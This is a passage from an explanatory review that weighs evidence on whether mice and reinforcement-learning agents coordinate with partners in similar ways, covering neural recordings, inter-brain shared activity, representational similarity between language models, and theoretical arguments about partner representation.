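The light method allowed more precise timing. Silencing for one second when both mice had entered the half of the chamber nearest the ports reduced the share of correct trials. The same silencing after a correct poke did not affect the trials that followed. An experimenter triggered the light by hand, and the researchers knew which group each mouse belonged to, so the timing may have been biased. However, the light made no difference in control mice that lacked the channel.

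These experiments show that cooperation depends on the ACC shortly before the poke, but not whether it depends on the neurons that track the partner. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the role of specific representations remains untested.

### How the agents learned the task

The agents moved on an 8-by-8 grid that a barrier split into two 4-by-8 halves. An agent poked by stepping onto its poke square near the top and drank by stepping onto its water square near the bottom. After each successful round, the poke and water squares moved to random positions. Unlike the mice, whose ports stayed in place, the agents could not succeed by repeating one well-timed route.

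Ten pairs of agents trained in two phases of 16 million steps each. In the first, non-cooperative phase, an agent earned 4 points whenever it poked and then drank, whatever its partner was doing. In the cooperative phase, partners had to poke within two steps of each other, and badly timed pokes now carried a penalty.

Under these rules, an agent loses 0.3 points by waiting three steps for an approaching partner, but loses 0.5 and earns nothing by poking alone. Waiting therefore scores better, even though the researchers never rewarded it directly. After the cooperative phase, the agents practised with a changing pool of partners and could then coordinate with agents they had never encountered.

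Trained agents made many more correct pokes and fewer misses than untrained ones. When one agent was at its poke square, its partner was on average less than one step from its own poke square. After the non-cooperative phase, by contrast, the partner could be almost anywhere.

The agents depended on information about each other, as the mice did. When the researchers removed the partner's position from the input of trained agents, correct trials fell sharply, but this did not affect agents trained only for separate rewards. Agents that never received this information learned to poke and drink but not to coordinate. Coordination also failed to develop when one agent received random rewards unrelated to the task. The researchers compare this with mouse pairs in which one mouse had already drunk its fill and poked much less, which kept both from earning rewards.

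### Waiting and the value of a partner's poke

The agents waited by staying still or moving back when their partner was further from its poke square. To measure this, the researchers tracked the difference between the two agents' distances from their squares. If one agent is 1 step away and the other is 5, the difference is 4. It shrinks to 3 if the nearer agent stays still while the other steps forward, but stays at 4 if both step forward.

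When one agent was more than two steps ahead, the gap tended to shrink before correct pokes but not before misses or in the non-cooperative phase. This is partly true by definition, because correct pokes have to fall within two steps of each other. Two other results are more informative. Agents correctly chose to hold much more often after cooperative training than before it. Agents that closed the gap more also earned more with unfamiliar partners, and this relationship accounted for about 25% of the variation in earnings among the 20 agents.

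The agents' value output, their running estimate of the reward still to come, also changed. In both phases it rose as an agent approached its own poke and fell afterwards. A partner's poke did not affect it in the non-cooperative phase but raised it markedly in the cooperative phase, though only when the agent was one or two steps from its own poke square. When the agent was further away, the value was no higher than in the non-cooperative phase.

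This pattern closely follows the reward rule. A partner's poke helps an agent only if the agent can still poke within two steps, so an accurate estimate of future reward must depend on both the partner's action and the agent's own position. The value output shows that the network combined the two correctly, but not how it did so.

### What the agents' units encoded

The researchers calculated unique variance for the agents' hidden states in the same way as for the mouse neurons. The partner accounted for more unique variance after cooperative training than after non-cooperative training, and the agent itself accounted for less. The fraction of units whose activity correlated with the agent's own distance from its poke square rose, as did the fraction whose activity correlated with the partner's distance.

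They also identified "hold" and "proceed" units. A hold unit's activity increased with the partner's distance from its poke square minus the agent's distance from its own, so it was most active when the agent was close and the partner was far away. A proceed unit was more active when both were close to their poke squares. Both kinds were more common after cooperative training.

These labels are based on correlations, so they may overstate what a unit encodes. A unit that responded only to the agent's own nearness would be more active whenever s was small, so it could correlate with p − s and count as a hold unit. It could also count as a proceed unit, because coordinating agents approach together and p would often be small at the same time. Unlike the unique-variance calculation, this classification doesn't remove the overlap between the two agents' movements.

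The researchers then ranked the units by the strength of these correlations and zeroed the activity of the top 1 to 40 units in each network.

| Units removed | Correct trials | Misses | Total pokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Fell sharply | Rose | Changed little |
| Proceed | Fell sharply | Did not rise | Fell by 73% |
| Random | Changed little | Changed little | Changed little |

Removing random units had little effect even when the researchers removed enough to match the variation in activity that the hold or proceed units contributed. The damage therefore depended on which units they removed, not just on how much variation was lost.

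The failures fit the labels. An agent without its hold units still poked but at the wrong time, while one without its proceed units mostly stopped poking. However, proceed units also track the agent's own distance from its poke square, so an agent without them might poke less because it has trouble finding the square. Removing units that tracked only the agent's own distance would help separate these explanations, but the main text does not include this test.

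### What the researchers compared

The parallels between mice and agents come from comparing a list of findings in mice with a list of findings in agents. The analyses behind the two lists often have the same name, but they differ in ways that affect what the parallels mean.

| Finding | In mice | In agents |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Staying near the port for more than 1.5 seconds until the partner arrives | Staying still or moving back while the partner is further away |
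| Stronger partner signal | With the partner visible than with it hidden | After training for joint rewards than after training for separate ones |
| Hold and proceed | Decoders distinguish types of trial from the activity of many neurons | Individual units correlate with the two agents' distances |
| Effect of disruption | Silencing ACC neurons in general | Removing units chosen by what they correlate with |

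The contrast in the second row is the most important, because it concerns the partner representation itself. In mice, the researchers compared the same trained animals with and without access to their partner, which tests whether the signal depends on current information. In agents, they compared the networks after two kinds of training, which tests whether learning to cooperate strengthens the signal. The mouse comparison doesn't test this, because a mouse that had only ever worked for its own water might represent a visible neighbour just as strongly as a cooperating mouse does.

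Both comparisons were possible in mice and in agents. The researchers trained mice for separate rewards and hid the partner from trained agents, but for these conditions the main text reports only behaviour, not partner representation. The closest mouse result to the agents' training effect is that, as training went on, more neurons responded to correct pokes and decoders became better at distinguishing correct pokes from misses. Those results concern the mouse's own action and its outcome, and don't isolate the partner's position.

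The results for the animal's or agent's own position also differ. The variance uniquely explained by this position changed little in mice when the partner was hidden, but fell in agents after cooperative training. Jiang and colleagues describe the agents' results as consistent with those from the mice. That description is fair for the variance explained by the partner's position, but not clearly for the variance explained by the agent's own. Because the mouse and agent experiments compared different conditions, it is hard to say whether mice and agents really differ.

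The comparison of hold and proceed has a similar problem. The mouse decoders show that activity across the ACC differs before different types of trial, but not that any single neuron tracks p − s, as the agents' hold units do. The same quantity might underlie both results, but the researchers would have to look for it in the mouse neurons to find out.

The main text gives no similarity score between the agents' units and the ACC neurons. Such a score would require matching conditions in the two systems, such as the same combinations of s and p. The researchers measured how far apart the activity patterns for approach, waiting and interaction were in mice, but the agents showed only waiting. The agents had their partner's exact position at every step, so the researchers did not expect them to approach or interact as the mice did.

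### How the researchers interpret the result

The article's summary makes much stronger claims than its abstract. The abstract calls the agents' strategies and representations "reminiscent" of those in the brain, while the summary describes a "remarkable convergence" and suggests that the principles are "fundamental organizational requirements for any intelligent system engaged in real-time cooperation". In *UCLA Health's Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate*, the senior author, Weizhe Hong, similarly refers to fundamental principles that "transcend the boundary between biological and artificial intelligence".

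The evidence supports the abstract's wording better, because one brain region in one species and one type of network can't show what every intelligent system requires, and the task may have led both the mice and the agents to track their partners. UCLA Health also calls the work the first direct comparison of cooperative learning in brains and AI. The comparison was direct in that both learned versions of the same task, but the researchers did not directly compare brain activity with network activity.

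The article also proposes using agents to test ideas that are hard to test in animals. This is a reasonable way to generate predictions. For example, the ablation results suggest that silencing only the mouse neurons that are active when the partner is far away would make a mouse poke too early. But experiments on agents can't confirm that prediction, and our confidence in it should depend on how similar the mechanisms are in agents and mice.

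*Learning to work with others*, a UCLA dissertation on the same mouse and agent experiments, uses findings from the mouse brain to design better agents. It reports that the brain processes information about self and partner separately and represents the partner's location relative to the animal. The dissertation's new agents therefore saw their surroundings from their own position and had two attention heads, which are parts of a network that select what to focus on. Without instruction, one head came to focus on the partner and the other on the environment. These agents handled unfamiliar social situations better than agents with one head or with a standard image-processing network. If anything, their success suggests that the mouse brain had features the original agents lacked, and it doesn't show that the two worked alike.

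### Which of the five claims the study supports

The study provides good support for a limited version of the claim that mice and agents behave alike. Both wait when their partner is distant, act when it is close, and do much worse without information about the partner. But the mice also approached and interacted with their partners, and the researchers did not test whether mice and agents make the same choices at the same distances.

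There is also reasonable evidence that information about the partner can be decoded from both the mice and the agents. A linear model could predict the partner's movements from ACC activity, and many of the agents' units correlated with the partner's distance, so a simple probe could read at least some of that information. In both, the partner variables explained variance that the individual's own position did not, so own position is unlikely to account for either result entirely. In the mice, part of the signal may still come from posture and head movements.

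The study did not test whether the activity has the same geometry or dynamics in mice and agents. Its evidence on whether the activity plays the same causal role comes from an intervention in each system, but the silencing in mice was too broad to match the removal of selected units in agents.

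## Do interacting agents develop the shared activity seen between animal brains?

Jiang and colleagues examined what each mouse or agent encodes about its partner, analysing one individual at a time. In an earlier study from the same UCLA laboratory, Zhang, Phi and colleagues analysed both members of a pair together. They found that activity in two interacting brains varies together over time, and that the same happens in two interacting agents. But they compared mice with other mice and agents with other agents, so the finding doesn't show that activity inside a mouse resembles activity inside an agent.

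### Recording two mice at once

The mice had no task or reward. Two mice that had never met spent 10 minutes on opposite sides of a solid, opaque board, then 20 minutes together in a small cage. They could sniff, follow or attack each other, or dig or groom on their own. They were active for about half of their time together, and about half of that activity was social. Miniature microscopes recorded calcium signals from both animals' dmPFC, the upper part of the mPFC.

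The researchers recorded 9,006 glutamatergic neurons from 13 pairs and 3,331 GABAergic neurons from a separate set of 14 pairs. Glutamatergic neurons excite the cells they connect to and make up most neurons in the cortex. GABAergic neurons are a minority and inhibit other cells.

A simple test is to average the activity of all the neurons in each mouse and correlate the two averages. The correlation was above chance for both types of neuron, and higher for GABAergic ones. But a mouse's average can stay flat even when its neurons respond to its partner, for example if half become more active when the partner approaches and the other half become less active.

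### Partial least squares correlation

To look beyond the average, the researchers used partial least squares correlation. Like the regression that Jiang and colleagues used, it looks for combinations that vary together, but here both are combinations of neurons, one in each brain. Let X be the first mouse's activity, with one row per neuron and one column per moment, and let Y be the second mouse's. After scaling every row to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the method forms the cross-covariance matrix

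C = X Yᵀ / T

where T is the number of moments. Each entry of C measures how closely one neuron in the first mouse varies with one neuron in the second. With 119 GABAergic neurons in each mouse, which was the average, C has 14,161 entries. A standard operation called singular value decomposition then rewrites C as

C = P Δ Qᵀ

The first column of P gives a weight to each neuron in the first mouse, and the first column of Q does the same for the second mouse. Summing each mouse's activity with these weights produces two signals with the largest possible covariance, which is the first singular value in Δ. Each later pair of columns gives the weights that maximize covariance while staying at right angles to the earlier ones.

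Suppose we record two agents, each with two units, at four moments. In each agent, one unit follows a signal that both agents share, and the other carries noise unique to that agent.

| Unit | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, common signal | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Agent 1, private noise | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Agent 2, common signal | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Agent 2, private noise | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

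Multiplying the two common-signal rows moment by moment and averaging gives 1. Doing the same with any other pair of rows, one from each agent, gives 0, so C has one non-zero entry and its singular values are 1 and 0. The first pair of weightings puts all the weight on the common-signal units and none on the private units. Each unit supplies half of its agent's variance, so 50% of the variance is shared.

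The method also works if no single unit follows the common signal. Suppose one of agent 1's units carries the signal plus the noise, and the other carries the signal minus the noise. Each unit correlates with the signal at only 0.71, but adding the two cancels the noise and recovers the signal exactly. The decomposition does this by giving both units equal weight.

In a real recording, the private noise in two brains would line up slightly by chance, so the second singular value would be a little above zero. The researchers therefore ran a shuffle control with 10,000 random shifts of one mouse's activity against the other's. A dimension counted as shared if both its covariance and its correlation exceeded 97.5% of the shuffled values. They tested the dimensions in order and stopped at the first that failed. The dimensions that passed make up the shared subspace, and the remaining activity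 makes up the unique subspace.

### What the mice shared

The shared subspace accounted for about 30% of the variance in GABAergic neurons and about 5% in glutamatergic neurons. This difference remained when the researchers analysed equal numbers of each type. Both types had several shared dimensions while the mice were together and none while the board separated them. In addition, 45% of GABAergic neurons responded to social behaviour, compared with 10% of glutamatergic neurons.

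The share of activity that moves together must be smaller than 30%, because that figure counts all of the variance along every direction that passes the test, and a direction can pass with a modest correlation. If activity along one direction correlates at 0.5 between two mice, for example, one mouse's signal linearly predicts only a quarter of the variance in the other's.

Most activity was unique to each mouse, even in GABAergic neurons. *A unifying mechanism governing inter-brain neural relationship during social interactions* (Zhang, Rose and Yartsev, 2022) similarly found that the brain activity of interacting bats varied together slowly, while the difference between their brains fluctuated quickly.

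The top shared dimension was most closely associated with aggressive behaviours such as attacking, so the shared activity was not specific to friendly or cooperative behaviour. Pairs of mice that spent more time attacking had a larger shared subspace in their GABAergic neurons, and attack time accounted for about 68% of the variation in subspace size between pairs. The researchers suggest that fighting mice have to pay close attention to each other. In humans, by contrast, the review *Integrating neural, physiological, and interoceptive measures in social interaction* reports that correlated brain activity is especially pronounced during cooperation. The two findings are compatible if the activity reflects how closely two individuals are engaged with each other, whatever their goals.

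### A chase between two agents

The artificial agents did not cooperate either. A "chaser" and an "explorer" moved around a 10-by-10 grid, each seeing only the 7-by-7 area around it. The explorer tried to visit new tiles, and the chaser tried to get in its way by colliding with it. Each agent had its own recurrent network of 256 units, much like the networks Jiang and colleagues used later. Ten pairs trained for 80 million steps each. The chasers learned to move towards the explorers, keep them in view and collide with them more often. The explorers' rewards rose early in training, then fell as the chasers improved.

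For comparison, ten other pairs trained on a non-social version of the task, in which agents could not see their partners and received no reward for collisions. These pairs learned to visit new tiles but collided no more often than untrained agents.

Decoders could detect from a trained social agent's units whether a collision was happening and whether the partner was approaching or escaping, but could not do so from a non-social agent's units. The same partial least squares analysis found many more shared dimensions in social pairs than in non-social ones. As in the mice, largely different units contributed to the top shared dimension and the top unique one, and the partner's behaviour explained more of the activity in the top shared dimension than in the network as a whole.

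The chasers also represented their partners more strongly than the explorers did, even when the researchers changed the reward sizes. Chasers that represented the explorer more strongly collided with it more often. Mice that were more aggressive and more inclined to chase also had stronger representations of their partners. The parallel is interesting, although any pursuer needs to know where its target is.

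The researchers tested whether the agents' activity was correlated only because they saw the same things. Each network receives its own agent's position and, when the partner is in view, the partner's, so two agents that can see each other receive the same two positions in swapped order. The researchers gave non-social agents either the same view of their partner as the social agents had or a view of the whole grid. These agents had almost no shared dimensions.

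So receiving the same information is not enough to produce shared activity. But a non-social agent has no reason to use its partner's position, and input that a network barely uses can't make its activity vary much. The control therefore doesn't rule out that the social agents' activity varies together simply because both networks use the same two positions. That would still result from learning to interact, but it would require only each agent's own representation of itself and its partner.

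The researchers also found shared dimensions in three other tasks, with different goals and network designs. The first, the closest to mutualistic cooperation, gave each agent one point for interacting with the other and a tenth of a point for exploring alone. In the second, a version of the prisoners' dilemma, an agent gained a point for any coin it picked up, but its partner lost two points if the coin was the partner's colour. The third was another pursuit game, with more complex visual input. Since shared dimensions appeared in all these tasks, they don't indicate that two agents are cooperating.

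### Does the shared activity do anything?

Zhang and colleagues tested this only in the agents. They took the chaser's top ten shared directions as the columns of P and replaced its hidden state h with

h′ = h − P Pᵀ h

before the network chose each action. In the two-unit example, P would contain only the common-signal unit, so the subtraction would set that unit to zero and leave the private one unchanged. The chasers then collided with explorers less often, kept them in view for less of the time and stayed further away. Removing a similar amount of variance along 25 random directions caused no significant loss.

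The experiment shows that the chaser needs the information carried by the shared dimensions. UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior* goes further, calling this direct evidence that synchronised patterns "causally drive social interactions". But the shared dimensions contain a lot of information about the explorer, and a chaser without it will chase badly whether or not synchrony matters. The random directions matched the shared dimensions in variance, but not in how much information they contained about the explorer or how strongly they influenced the chaser's actions.

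In these agents, at least, synchrony also can't drive behaviour separately from what each network represents, because the chaser's choice of action depends only on its own hidden state. If an experimenter scrambled the explorer's units but moved the explorer along exactly the same path, the correlation between the two networks would disappear, but the chaser would behave just as before.

*Hyperscanning Alone Cannot Prove Causality. Multibrain Stimulation Can* (Novembre and Iannetti, 2021) argues that recording from several brains at once (hyperscanning) can't show whether synchrony helps people interact, and that testing this requires stimulating the brains simultaneously. Removing dimensions from only one agent is not an equivalent experiment, because it changes the information that agent has as well as how closely it matches its partner.

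### Could the brains simply be responding to the same things?

No nerve connects one brain to another, so anything that correlates their activity must either pass through the animals' senses and movements or come from outside both of them. *Socializing Sensorimotor Contingencies* identifies shared sensory input and coordinated movement as the likely candidates. Two people watching the same film in different cities could have correlated brain activity without interacting. Partial least squares correlation can't distinguish interaction from shared input, since the common signal in the worked example could be either a partner's behaviour or a noise in the room. The review *An embedded and embodied neuroscience of interpersonal synchrony* describes separating genuine coupling from a by-product of shared behaviour as a persistent challenge.

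A common control compares real pairs with pseudo-pairs, which researchers create afterwards by matching individuals who did not interact. In *Measuring information alignment in hyperscanning research with representational analyses*, Varlet and Grootswagers (2024) simulated hyperscanning data using controlled visual stimuli. When they changed the content but kept the timing the same, standard measures of synchrony fell only slightly. Lower synchrony in pseudo-pairs may therefore mean only that events happened to the two individuals at different times.

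This weakness affects one of the mouse controls. Zhang, Phi and colleagues found no correlation above chance between mice from different pairs, but those mice had also sniffed, fought and rested at different times. The opaque board is a better control for common surroundings. Mice on either side of it were in the same room at the same time, with the same light and noise, and had no shared dimensions. But the board also prevented contact, so the mice had little opportunity to coordinate their movements.

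The researchers therefore measured the movements themselves. They tracked 75 features of posture and motion, including the direction of each mouse's head, and looked for combinations of movements that correlated between partners. These coordinated movements accounted for only 9% of the variation in behaviour. The share rose to 20% when one mouse was attacking or chasing and the other was defending itself or escaping.

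All the measured behaviour of both mice explained about 28% of the variance in the GABAergic shared subspace. The partner's uncoordinated behaviour uniquely explained about 6% of the variance, or a fifth of that 28%. This is good evidence that the shared activity includes some representation of the partner and does not come entirely from two mice moving together. It also partly answers the concern that posture and head movements could explain the partner signal in Jiang and colleagues' mice.

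Behaviour left about 72% of the variance in the shared subspace unexplained. Some of this is probably noise, and some may come from actions the cameras could not capture. Arousal may also contribute. If a fight makes both mice more alert, activity that increases with alertness will rise in both brains, even in neurons that carry no information about the other animal.

### Separating shared input from shared understanding

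*Collaborative rule learning promotes interbrain information alignment* (Moerel, Grootswagers and colleagues, 2025) separated some of these causes more cleanly in human pairs. Twenty-four pairs sat back to back at identical screens while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. They saw 16 images that varied in four ways: thick or thin lines, wavy or straight lines, high or low contrast, and a circular or square outline. Each pair first agreed on two of these features and used them to sort the images into four groups. Both people then categorised the images over 640 trials, with feedback on whether both, one or neither had answered correctly.

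To exclude movement, the researchers changed the buttons for the four groups on every trial and showed them only one second after the image, so nobody could prepare to press a particular button during the analysed second.

The researchers also compared the geometry of the two people's brain activity rather than its moment-to-moment synchrony. For each person, at each moment after an image appeared, they used a decoder to distinguish between the images in every possible pair. Higher accuracy meant that the brain's responses to the two images differed more. Sixteen images form 120 pairs, so each person had a profile of 120 accuracies at each moment. The researchers then correlated the two people's profiles.

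The pseudo-pairs consisted of people who had seen the same images in the same order but had not worked together. From 45 to 180 milliseconds after an image appeared, real pairs and pseudo-pairs were equally aligned, as expected from seeing the same images. During several intervals between 185 and 425 milliseconds, real pairs were more closely aligned than pseudo-pairs. This late alignment lasted longer in the second half of the experiment, when the partners' answers had also become more alike.

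Part of the difference arose because partners used the same rules, whereas people in pseudo-pairs often used different ones. In an exploratory analysis of 16 pairs, the researchers compared real partners with strangers who had independently chosen the same rules, and found that real partners were still more closely aligned. The extra alignment disappeared when participants saw the same images in a task where the groups no longer mattered.

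This is stronger evidence than a drop in synchrony, because the comparison held the images and their order fixed. It suggests that working together changes how two people represent what they see. But the result doesn't require a live link between their brains, because partners could talk during 19 breaks and received the same feedback, which gave them plenty of opportunity to develop similar ways of doing the task. The experiments with mice and chasing agents included no comparable test to separate what a pair had learned together from what both individuals were responding to at the time.

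### Similarity before two models meet

Two networks can also be alike before they interact. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) tested whether such similarity predicts how well language models cooperate. They paired 23 models with publicly available weights in all 276 possible combinations, including each model with a copy of itself. Without letting the models interact, they gave each one the same texts and compared the resulting activity using centred kernel alignment, a similarity score from 0 to 1.

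The pairs then played four games that involved cooperation. In one, a model chose a secret word and gave a one-word hint, and its partner tried to guess the word. In another, models could pay into a common pot that grew by 30% and was split equally. Each dollar paid in returned only 65 cents to the model that paid it, so this was a social dilemma, unlike the mutualistic tasks given to mice. In the other two games, the models had to divide a dollar without together asking for more than a dollar, and choose a number close to two-thirds of the average choice.

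Pairs with more similar representations did better in all four. In the guessing game, the predicted number of correct answers was 66% higher for the most similar pair than for the least similar. The effect was small in the number game, which has one best strategy regardless of the partner. In that game, representational similarity no longer significantly predicted performance once the researchers accounted for how similar the models' choices were.

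Four creative tasks showed the opposite pattern. Two models pooled ideas for a story, a biography, a haiku or the benefits of a holiday, and each then wrote its own version. More similar pairs produced fewer distinct responses, but response quality did not depend on similarity. A similar partner presumably contributes fewer ideas that are new to the model.

The relationship between similarity and cooperation remained after Potter and colleagues accounted for differences in general ability and size, and for whether the two models were identical, came from the same family, or split text into pieces the same way. It was strongest for similarity in the early layers, so they suggested that a shared grounding in words and their meanings is important, which would make sense in a word-guessing game. But they did not alter any model's representations, so similar training data could explain both the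 similarity and the better cooperation.

### Why similarity and shared activity are different

Potter and colleagues' score compares how two networks respond to the same input. A measure of shared activity has to compare what two networks are doing at the same time, when their inputs may be quite different. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models*, point out that standard similarity scores can't be applied to models in conversation, because each model is given its own character, goals and instructions. They instead tested how well a linear formula could predict one model's activity from its partner's during the preceding turn.

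Their measure of synchrony fell when one model read the conversation without taking part, and when they paired turns that were further apart. Shared text could explain the second drop, because both models read the same growing conversation and their texts overlap most at neighbouring turns. Pairs with higher synchrony also performed better socially. But among the six pairings of Llama models, accounting for how well the models followed instructions reduced the correlation from 0.99 to 0.27, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few pairs.

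The four measures match up activity in different ways:

| Study | What the researchers match | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Phi and colleagues | The same moment | Activity in two mice or two agents varies together |
| Moerel and colleagues | The same image | Two people distinguish the images in similar ways |
| Zhang, Zhu and colleagues | Neighbouring turns in a conversation | One model's activity predicts its partner's |
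| Potter and colleagues | The same text, read separately | Two models organise the texts in similar ways |

Two agents can be highly similar without sharing activity. Suppose two copies of a trained chaser pursue different explorers on separate grids. The copies respond identically to any input, so they are perfectly similar. But the two grids are independent, so the copies' activity is correlated only by chance.

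Shared activity doesn't imply high similarity either. Suppose a chaser has a unit whose activity rises steadily as the explorer gets closer, while the explorer has a unit that switches on only when the chaser is within two tiles. Both units become more active as the agents approach each other during a chase, so the analysis would find a shared dimension. Yet only the first unit's activity differs between a partner five tiles away and one eight tiles away.

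A mouse and an artificial agent never interact with each other, so their activity cannot vary together through interaction. Comparing them directly requires measuring how similar their activity is in matching situations.

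## Would any network that solves the task represent its partner?

The task alone could make a mouse's activity resemble an agent's, so it helps to know how much similarity to expect before measuring it. In the task of Jiang and colleagues, an agent at its poke square should poke if its partner is near the partner's own square and wait if the partner is far away. The agent's choice depends only on its hidden state, so if that state were the same in both situations, the agent would act the same way in both and be wrong in one. A successful agent must therefore have different activity when its partner is near and when it is far. The same is true of a mouse that coordinates by keeping track of its partner. On this argument, finding partner information in both the mouse and the agent shows only that they solved the same task.

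The argument holds for the distinction between near and far, but it doesn't establish what else a network represents about its partner, in what form, or how much of the network's activity this takes up. It also doesn't establish where in a brain the information should be. An agent with a single hidden layer has only one place for it, whereas a mouse could track its partner without using the ACC.

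### What success requires

The argument also covers facts that an agent can't observe and has to infer, such as how fast a partner works. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, considered an agent that can end up in the same state under two hidden conditions, where the actions that are good under one are bad under the other. They proved that an agent that does nearly as well as possible under both must have different memories in the two cases. If it reaches the state at the same time t in both, the difference D between the two sets of memories satisfies

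D ≥ 1 − 2ε / (ρ γᵗ g)

D is 0 if the memories are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. The agent falls short of the best possible total reward by at most ε, it reaches the state with probability at least ρ, and a wrong action there loses at least g in reward. The factor γᵗ discounts later rewards. Suppose the agent reaches the state in 80% of episodes, a wrong action there loses 4 points, and the agent falls 0.4 points short of the best total. Without discounting, D is then at least 1 − 0.8/3.2 = 0.75, and an ideal decoder could identify the condition from one memory at least 87.5% of the time.

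A linear decoder might do much worse, because the theorem doesn't specify the form of the difference. The theorem also requires no difference if one action is good under both conditions. For example, an agent waiting at its square could treat a partner five steps away and a partner eight steps away as the same, since it should wait for either. Training did give Jiang and colleagues' agents a reason to distinguish the two, because the same hidden state also produced an estimate of future reward, and a more distant partner means a longer wait. But the training algorithm, not the task, requires that estimate.

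An agent may also have to predict what its partner will do. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict how its environment changes. They recover these predictions by giving the agent a choice between two goals and noting which it pursues. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and act partly at random. A partner is part of the environment, but both results concern agents with many goals, and the poking agents had only one. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate outcome of its actions doesn't need to learn these predictions. Their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its predictions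 to plan.

Decoding a partner's position from an agent is even weaker evidence when the agent receives that position as input. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) decoded a simple input feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. Random connections preserve much of the input information, so an untrained network is a better baseline than chance. Jiang and colleagues' comparison of cooperatively and non-cooperatively trained agents avoids this problem because both sets of networks received the partner's position.

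### When the partner doesn't matter

If networks keep information about their partners because it is useful, they should keep less of it when it is not. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, tested this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share the reward for each soup they deliver. The learning agent had a recurrent network of 128 units. Its partners had fixed policies and differed in how often they could act when preparing ingredients and when serving soup. The agent did not receive these speeds as input, but it could decide which job its partner did, so it benefited from learning which one the partner was faster at.

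The researchers paired trained agents with 46 different partners in five kitchen layouts and trained linear probes to predict the partner's speed from the agent's hidden state. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than a baseline trained on random numbers, but they improved as the agent gained experience with its partner. When the researchers swapped the partner halfway through for one with the opposite strengths, soup production recovered, and the agent's hidden states moved towards those typical with that kind of partner.

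Other agents trained with the same range of partners but could not choose their partner's job. Probes read partner speed much less accurately from these agents, less accurately even than from agents that had trained with only one partner. When the researchers made the learning agent itself faster, it settled on a policy that did not depend on the partner's abilities. A network that works with a partner for a shared reward therefore represents that partner in detail only if the information affects what the agent should do.

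Part of the difference between the groups may arise because the probe is partly decoding the agent's choice of job instead of the partner's speed. An agent that assigns jobs probably has activity that reflects the job it has just assigned, and that choice depends on which job the partner does faster. The researchers also kept only the best of five training runs for each layout, so the results don't show how much successful networks differ from one another.

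In another experiment, "blind" agents observed only their own location, their orientation and what they were holding. Their partners ranged from reliable to almost entirely random. The blind agents averaged 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for recurrent agents that had trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that the blind agents had learned to model their partners, but they infer this from the number of soups and did not probe the hidden state. A blind agent could also do well without estimating its partner's ability, by remembering which jobs still needed doing and making up for whatever its partner had left undone.

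### Simple rules that look like teamwork

Even when agents need information about their partners, they may need very little. Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, trained one, two or three simulated predators to catch a prey. Each predator learned separately and treated the others as part of its environment. When the predators were slower than the prey, a lone predator rarely succeeded, but two that shared the reward did much better than two independent hunters would. (For example, if one hunter succeeds 20% of the time, two that ignore each other should succeed 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the time.) One predator usually chased the prey while the other blocked its escape.

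The predators' inputs included the relative positions and velocities of the others, but not the distance between the other predator and the prey, which the network would have to work out. The researchers plotted the activity of the last hidden layer on a two-dimensional map. The activity was clearly organised by both predators' distances from the prey in predators that shared rewards, but not in those rewarded only for their own catches, although both groups received the same inputs. The researchers judged this from the colouring of the map, which is a less exact test than a decoder. But the result suggests, as the Overcooked experiment does, that the reward affects which information is prominent in a network's activity.

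Tsutsui and colleagues also hand-wrote simple rules that made two predators hunt in a similar way. Each predator checks which of the two is closer to the prey and, in some cases, whether a distance is below a fixed threshold. It then chases, takes a shortcut, approaches, or waits near the top or bottom of the arena. The researchers argue that collaborative hunting doesn't require animals to reason about each other's minds.

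These rules use the other predator's position, so they don't contradict the necessity argument. But they reduce that position to one or two yes-or-no facts, such as whether the other predator is closer. The activity of some neurons in the mouse ACC seems to vary smoothly with a partner's distance, which is more information than such rules would need. Shared reward isn't always necessary for effective group hunting, since three predators did about equally well with shared and individual rewards.

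### Coordinating by routine

The necessity argument applies only when the best action depends on where the partner is, which isn't the case if both partners follow a routine. *A Novel Cooperative Behavior Assay in Rats Reveals Distinct Social Coordination Strategies* (Shukla, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of rats on two facing W-shaped mazes, each with three reward wells. The rats could earn milk only by poking their noses into matching wells at the same time.

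The researchers also simulated a simplified version of the task with three types of agent. "Partner-aware" agents knew their own location and their partner's, "partner-unaware" agents knew only their own, and random agents used no information. The first two types learned with a table of expected rewards instead of a neural network. A pair could earn a reward by choosing the same location, unless it was the last one rewarded. After the researchers halved the chance that a match would earn a reward, partner-aware agents reached about 70% of the best possible performance, while partner-unaware agents did worse than random ones.

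Shukla and colleagues conclude that partner information is critical for learning to cooperate. Yet two agents without it could match every time if they started at the same location and both moved from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 1. The simulated agents evidently did not find this solution, which shows that partner information makes the task easier to learn, but not that every successful pair must use it.

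The real rats may have moved partly towards such a routine. Early on, pairs often succeeded when the follower looked at the leader before moving. With training, ordinary rats relied less on looking and more often arrived at the wells almost together. When only half of the matches earned milk, they also began visiting all three wells in a regular order. Rats without a working *Fmr1* gene, used as a model of Fragile X syndrome, continued to rely on watching their partners.

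The researchers describe the ordinary rats' later strategy as predicting the partner. A shared routine could explain some of it, but probably not all, because the rats' performance fell when an opaque barrier hid them from each other and white noise masked their sounds. The study included no neural recordings and compared the agents with the rats only in general terms, not choice by choice.

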